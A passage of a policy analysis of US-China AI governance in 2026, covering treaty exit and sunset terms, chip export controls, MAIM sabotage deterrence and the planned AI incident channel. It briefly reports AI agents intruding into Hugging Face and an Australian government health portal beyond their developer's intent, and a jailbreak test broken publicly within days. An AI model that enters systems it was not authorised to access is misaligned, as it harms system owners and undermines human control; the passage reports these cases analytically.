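| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
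| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a few look doubtful. Finke rates the option without an ending condition low for precedent in his text but medium in his table. His high rating for the verifiability of an incident-free period seems inconsistent with his remark that people may dispute whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. An incident-free period with weaker systems is also weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

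Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing limits, but nobody has found a good way to measure it. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition, governments would have relaxed the limits based on a result that soon proved wrong. An expert council could weigh more evidence, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

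Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation works out the conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. According to the GovAI report *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, the prospect of radical change is a reason to agree early, but it also makes it hard to know what to agree on.

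Leaving the conditions until later makes signing easier, but it postpones the two criteria that Finke's table leaves unrated, accuracy and verifiability. It also favours any government that wants the limits to end, since that government can reject every proposal and wait. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, the limits continue by default until the parties agree to change them. Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so Finke's organisation might run out of time.

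Fixed end dates also cause problems. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing, and lobbyists can time their campaigns to the date. Several limits in the Iran nuclear deal were due to expire after ten to fifteen years, and President Trump cited these sunset clauses when he withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

### Withdrawal

A government that may change its mind about AI will want the agreement to include a way out before it signs, but its partners will want that way out to be hard to use. More states will join if leaving is easy, but each has to keep its chips and researchers ready in case the others leave. If leaving is hard, members can rely on each other more, but the states with the most to lose may stay away, or join and cheat.

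Past treaties show both problems. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice to withdraw and holds a state at war to its promises until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has signed it, though they object to far more than its exit clause. The Paris climate agreement lets a party leave with a year's notice once it has been in force for three years. The United States is the only party to have left, which it has done twice, but seven months after a 2025 deadline only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new emissions plans. Leaving out the exit clause doesn't avoid the problem either, because general treaty law sometimes lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outside country about to overtake the members would be a likely case.

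The AI proposals differ sharply on exit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows withdrawal after 12 months, during which the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. The state would also lose its right to AI infrastructure, and the other parties could act against it if it resumed dangerous work. Withdrawal would therefore not free a state from the treaty's main prohibition. Few governments with an AI industry are likely to accept these terms unless they already fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

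Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice if it could point to extraordinary events. He bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he imagines a member having to respond when an outsider starts building. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would drop the withdrawal clause. Four months suits the state that leaves, but it gives the other members little time if the departing state is the danger, since its data centres are already built.

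Several design choices reduce the conflict. Inspectors could stay through the notice period to keep a departing state from using it to gain a secret head start. The treaty could also list the events that justify leaving, such as an outsider's training run above the limit, which would reassure a nervous government without giving it a general excuse to leave. MIRI's drafters mention placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them if their owner withdrew. This would strongly discourage withdrawal but also make joining less attractive.

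Short terms with a thorough inspection before each renewal may be the most promising choice. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of a pause, so it couldn't get ahead during a one-year term even if nobody noticed the violation. By the end of that year, the catch-up time has fallen to 8.6 months, so the next term would have to be shorter. The protection works only if governments are prepared to restart development when an inspection fails. If they renew out of habit, a secret project can continue from one term into the next.

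## Restriction without consent: export controls and threats

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to restrict it without the rival's agreement. Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips by national law, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from using two American models. Some strategists would go further and threaten to sabotage any country's rush to build superintelligence. Supporters say such pressure gives the United States something to trade for an agreement, while opponents say it destroys the trust an agreement needs and drives China to make its own chips.

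### Closing one gap after another

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. BIS (2023) said the rules were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Nvidia could no longer freely sell China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, so it made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, with links between chips that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The slower links kept the chips legal to sell there, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

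In October 2023 BIS closed this gap with a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limit. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the aim of these rules as "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its chip industry.

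By then Chinese companies were also renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the world market with its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule exempted 18 allies and set caps for most other countries. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

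### Permission to sell the H200

The Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, then approved sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December it also allowed sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25% fee. Trump argued that the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

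BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions. Officials would consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exports of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The new policy applied only to chips going to China and Macau, so a Chinese company seeking chips for its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal.

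Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Each approved chip is at least as fast as an H100, so if China had about two million H100-equivalents, the approved chips would have increased its stock by more than 40%. But according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a Commerce official told Congress in July that very few had been shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s.

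Beijing seems to be part of the reason. In January, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, believed China was "rejecting" the H200. China had also raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington approved it.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on chips that Chinese companies use without importing them, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

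| Situation | What the rule requires | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence, wherever the data centre is | Systems used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them |
| Chips go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, whatever the use | Recipients with an American headquarters or parent, subject to monthly reports |
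| A data centre already serves Chinese companies on a large scale | Licence within 90 days | None for American operators |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country that needs licences, with an exception for approved entities, but other law firms' summaries list only the other five. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that about 40 countries already needed licences before the rule and that officials will consider applications for data centres case by case.

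Press reports differ on the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is around 1% of a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but more than nine times MIRI's ceiling and enough to train DeepSeek-V3 three times. The rule therefore targets frontier training and leaves Chinese companies free to rent enough computing power for smaller models.

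BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so splitting a large job between sites that work as one doesn't avoid the threshold. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. The rule also covers chips delivered earlier. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it starts using these chips for Chinese customers above the threshold.

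Enforcement relies heavily on paperwork. An exporter must ask who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power because nothing crossed a border, and it had urged Congress to give it authority over remote access. The House passed a bill to do so in January, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

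### Cutting off a model

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The government had already shown that it could restrict a model without that control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could no longer provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own employees, without a licence.

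Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the US order. The company said officials had given it no specific details of their security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

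The US government can evidently restrict transfers of a model overnight, without a vote in Congress. But this order restricted allies as much as rivals and also stopped lawful domestic use. It ended too soon to show whether such an order would slow the spread of AI abilities, and a longer one would give friendly governments a strong reason to stop depending on American models.

Chip controls don't prevent distillation, which needs only access to a model's answers. In April 2025, the House select committee on China claimed in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had very likely copied American models this way. The following year, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large-scale copying. If the accusations are true, a company that can't buy enough chips can still benefit from the chips used to train American models.

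### Delay or prevention

Large numbers of chips have reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Chinese companies got other chips through a gap in American licensing that lasted about a year. Quartz (2026) cites one source in the supply chain who put the number of these chips in the hundreds of thousands. The Commerce Department issued guidance on the gap in May 2026 but let companies keep using chips they had bought without a licence, which the hawkish think tank FDD (2026) criticised.

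China has far less computing power than the United States, and its factories have struggled to make up the difference. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports an estimate from John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, that Huawei's manufacturer would produce 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies would deploy 14 million AI processors. The Chinese figure assumed no growth in output since 2024 and covers only one product, so it is weak evidence of China's capacity in late 2026. Huawei has at times supplied more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia.

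In a letter covered by The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar said that Huawei's gains came from a chip obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it. He had reason to stress this because he wanted controls to continue, but outsiders can test his prediction.

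China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, by Epoch AI's figures, yet open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, trail the frontier by only three to ten months on most tests. Published research, efficient engineering and perhaps distillation have made up for much of the missing hardware. The small gap shows that export controls haven't kept China far from the frontier, but it doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

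The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). As a rough calculation, suppose perfect enforcement of the November rule removed both and left China with 60% of the forecast total. China would regain the forecast level in about nine months if its remaining supply doubled every year, or in about eighteen months if doubling took two years. These growth rates are assumptions, and real enforcement will be imperfect.

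A delay of that length could help governments that used it to negotiate or prepare defences. It would not prevent China from building superintelligence, and it would not restrain American laboratories at all.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines controls with threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025. It proposes tracking AI chips much as governments track fissile material and guarding model weights against theft, largely to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Between great powers, it relies on a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

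Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A state that controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and one that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. They think rivals would also have the means to intervene, because data centres are large and vulnerable. Rivals could start with espionage, move on to covert interference with training runs and then to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing to dominate the others.

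The paper claims that the major AI powers are already in this position. It recommends making the threat more stable, for instance by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Plan A uses the same vulnerability, but both sides would agree to it in advance.

One objection to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack everybody can see, while under MAIM a government has to attack first, based on an uncertain estimate of how close its rival is to dominance. A bid for dominance may look like ordinary commercial development until late, particularly if the decisive advance is an algorithm. Defenders can reply that a final push would probably still need enormous data centres, and that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since a government unsure where the line is may stay well short of it.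 But uncertainty about the line also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

It is also doubtful whether anyone would carry out the threat. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. The Soviets showed no interest, the United States didn't attack alone, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, because both countries now have nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM answer that sabotage can begin far below the level of war. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war.

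But Iran soon replaced the centrifuges, and a damaged AI project could also recover, especially if its developers kept copies of the weights elsewhere. The saboteurs might then have to repeat their attacks for years, risking escalation each time. A threatened state would also have reason to bury, disperse or hide its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors can point out that this is slow and expensive, which already reduces the gain from racing. But hidden sites would make a later agreement harder to verify, and a government that expects sabotage will be less willing to show inspectors where its machines are.

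MAIM is most convincing as a warning against an open, concentrated sprint for superintelligence. It offers little protection when two countries advance gradually side by side, because neither gives the other a clear reason to strike.

### Bargaining power and Beijing's answer

China responded to the November rule within a day. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that violated understandings between the two sides, according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in the state-run Global Times. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation", The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. In 2025 the ministry had warned that anyone who helped carry out American guidance against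 Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law (SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* quotes the statement). Companies in third countries may therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules.

The strength of this reaction is evidence that the controls give Washington some leverage, which it has already used. In July 2025 it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume supplies of rare earth magnets, and The Business Times describes a later tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. In both cases China supplied minerals in return and didn't have to limit its AI. China also has leverage over Washington, because it could threaten to stop the minerals again.

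According to the Congressional Research Service, some former American officials point out that trading national security controls for concessions or revenue breaks with Washington's past refusal to bargain over them. Now that Washington has accepted 25% of the price of an H200, it is harder to tell Beijing that only limits on AI development will bring relief from controls. Frequent policy changes add to the problem. Chinese negotiators saw Washington restrict the H20 and then allow it, open sales of the H200, and shut off access to rented chips days before a summit.

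The damage to trust hasn't ended diplomacy. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week and reached their understanding on military AI. American officials had complaints too, including that rare earth magnets were arriving more slowly than China had promised. The controls are one of several sources of distrust, and removing them wouldn't by itself persuade either government that the other would keep an AI agreement.

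Export controls didn't create China's ambition to make its own chips, but they probably strengthened it by giving Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, a reason to buy domestic ones. In 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, China set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The day after the November announcement, shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9% while those of AI developers fell, evidently because investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term but eventually help the country's chip industry.

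Controls on chip exports become less useful for securing an agreement as China's chip factories improve. Trump argued that selling China the H200 would keep it dependent for longer, but the policy can't do that if China won't take the chips. Tighter controls preserve the present gap in computing power but push China to look for substitutes faster. Gan's model gives some support for keeping the gap, because a mutual pause between equals never holds in it. However, Roussel and colleagues find that a country far behind has more reason to take risks.

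The controls are also producing records that a later agreement could use. Exporters must now find out who rents large numbers of chips, American companies' shipments to five countries will appear in monthly reports, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. But these records go to governments that want to restrict China, and they leave out Chinese-made chips and most chips in the United States. Beijing would be unlikely to accept them as a shared register unless American data centres came under the same scrutiny.

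## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States talked to China about the dangers of AI while tightening its chip controls. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. These agreements are all declarations, and none limits what either country may build.

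### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments made their best-documented promise about military AI in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their written summaries of the meeting.

The promise required them to give up little, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. It also allowed AI to influence the decision, for example by warning of an attack or recommending a response. Neither side offered the other a way to check compliance, and it is hard to see how one could, because the evidence would be in the procedures and software of a nuclear command system. Biden left office two months later, and the understanding did not bind his successor.

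### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a formal dialogue on governing it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was hopeful, arguing that the visit had given AI a more pragmatic place in talks between the two countries. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

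The talks took four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, described them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. Officials had met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI talks in one sentence and does not describe their content.

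China's Commerce Ministry says the AI dialogue took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can offer something in return for restraint, which a leading country may need before it accepts limits. But this arrangement also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two governments had extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November.

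Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the only AI commitments of the year that both governments put in writing. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry listed the same two items in an eight-point consensus. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

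A commitment to exchange views is easy to keep. Outsiders can check whether the meetings take place, but a government could attend them all without changing anything at home. Just before the fact sheet appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet hardly changed that, because it set no rules for either country's AI developers.

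The two accounts also differed on a small point of terminology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to write "artificial intelligence". The American account presented Chinese politeness as an agreement, which is a reason for caution about later promises that only American officials have reported.

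### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command.

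Sharing test methods would be more useful than a general exchange of views. If two governments ever agree to limit dangerous abilities, they will need similar ways of measuring them, or each will dispute the other's results. But Bessent was describing what he hoped to achieve, and neither government appears to have published an outcome of the November round by early December. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November records that Xi called for coordination against AI risks and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

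The reported understanding on military AI comes from Bessent's television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement is broader and would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the second would allow drones to pick targets by themselves once a general had ordered the attack.

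Even the broader version does not define "involved." Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. The promise as reported sets no such limits. An officer who approves a recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy the promise, and an observer in another country could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision.

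The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is an appeal for cooperation rather than a rule for armed forces. Bessent may well have reported a private conversation accurately, but without a Chinese text, Beijing could later deny having promised anything specific.

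On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that "super intelligence" might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Date | Promise | Who reported it | What outsiders could check |
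|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | Nothing |
| May 2026 | A formal dialogue on AI | China's Foreign Ministry in May; both governments by September | Whether talks take place |
| September 2026 | Further rounds of the dialogue, and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in writing | Whether talks take place and whether the channel opens |
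| 10 November 2026 | An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent, as an expectation | Nothing until a government publishes results |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in an interview | Nothing |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference | Nothing until the guardrails have terms |

The promises between the United States and China became broader during 2026, going from holding talks to restraining their militaries and perhaps AI itself, but the two broadest promises are the least well documented.

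### Did the 2026 incidents bring the governments together?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. In both cases, an AI system entered real computers that its developer had not meant it to enter. The affected country could mistake such an intrusion for a deliberate attack, so the United States and China have good reason to be able to contact each other quickly.

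The order of events suggests that the incidents influenced what the two governments discussed more than whether they talked. Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The incident channel came in September, after the attack, and one of its likely uses is to report this kind of event.

Trump's position also shifted a little. CBS News reported him saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but by 20 November he was promising joint guardrails. WGCU notes that growing technology outages had put him under pressure at home and led him to replace the White House's cyber director, but it does not say that AI agents caused the outages. His meetings with Xi, the midterm elections and the outages could all have contributed to the shift, but the public record doesn't show which of them did.

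There is less evidence that the incidents changed Beijing's position. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control in both September and November. The intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia also involved American models, so Chinese officials could treat them as failures of American companies rather than as a reason to restrain their own. Bessent blames Chinese models for cyberattacks. If each government thinks the danger comes mainly from the other's laboratories, more incidents could increase distrust as easily as cooperation.

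### What an incident channel needs

People have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A nuclear accident is fairly easy to define, and governments own the weapons. With AI, companies will usually learn of an incident before their government does, so governments need domestic reporting rules, which Paul Triolo thinks must come first.

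The two countries also need to agree on what counts as an incident. American specialists interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.
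- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

The threshold affects which of the 2026 incidents the United States would have had to report to China. Triolo's trigger would have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, an American company, but not the one at the Australian portal, because Australia is a third country. Chan's might not have required a report on either, since neither intrusion is known to have caused harm on the scale of a closed hospital. A low threshold would produce many warnings and reveal more about each country's laboratories. A high one would be easier to accept, but the other government might not learn of an incident until the damage was done.

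Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to answer alerts, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two countries' experience with military hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

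A warning is useful only if the government that receives it believes it. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, Washington would say it was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to hand over the agent's logs, which could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses the agent had found in Chinese systems. Arms inspections raise the same problem on a larger scale, since evidence that reassures one side can endanger the other. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

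A working incident channel would make an accident less likely to lead to conflict, but it would still not be an AI nonproliferation agreement, because it would not limit the development or transfer of AI. A company could report a serious accident and continue training the same model, and neither country would have to withhold chips, weights or algorithms from anyone. If both governments chose to race for superintelligence, the channel would not prevent it.

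It could still help both governments prepare for limits, because their officials would know each other, their companies would be used to reporting, and they would have agreed on the definition of a serious incident. A treaty that tied its limits to the number of serious incidents, one of the conditions Finke considers, would need such a definition. But leaders could also point to the channel as proof that they were dealing with the danger and put off harder decisions.

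### What each government says about slowing down

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". The next day he promised joint guardrails. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since a deal between two presidents isn't a global regulator, and he stressed that it would be "the two of us". This is somewhat encouraging for both MIRI's draft and Plan A, because both begin with Washington and Beijing, but much less so for the worldwide bodies they would later create.

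Trump still has strong reasons to race. At the same press conference he said that the United States was leading, that China was second, and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A leader who believes this values victory very highly, and in Aarne and Petrie's model he would join an agreement only if he also thought racing was very likely to end in catastrophe. Trump also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which rules out Plan A's idea of placing some in Mongolia as hostages to good behaviour.

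Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". On this view, the United States can cooperate on how armies use AI while developing it as fast as it likes.

China asks for more international regulation than the United States does, but hasn't publicly offered to slow down either. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But China could meet all of Xi's requests without cancelling any training runs. A standard can govern how companies test a model or label its output, and a requirement for human control applies to how people use AI, whatever its abilities. The two governments disagree more about who should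 write the rules than about whether development should stop at some level.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. His reading fits Bessent's remarks. China might accept joint risk management on those terms because it could keep trying to catch up, which a cap that froze the American lead would prevent.

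### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks and builds some confidence between them.

Others who favour talks also have modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and thought the realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to make AI safer. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. But AI may advance faster than gradual diplomacy. The governments took four months to go from agreeing on a dialogue to holding it, and MIRI's drafters expect better algorithms to cut the computing power needed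 for a given ability by about a third in the same length of time.

Critics suspect that China benefits from talking without reaching a conclusion. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan says the meetings have achieved Xi's aim, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says the United States has gained nothing strategically. If they are right, an open-ended AI dialogue would suit China, which is behind and needs time. But the dialogue also does little harm to the United States, because it does not stop American companies from moving further ahead.

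The two countries' trade promises give some indication of how well they keep their word. In November, China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but it had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare earth exports remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. The United States let its new rule on renting chips take effect on the day that Trump and Xi met. Customs statistics reveal trade shortfalls, but nothing comparable would show whether a country had kept a promise about its military software. Such a promise therefore requires more trust than the two countries' record on trade has so far justified.

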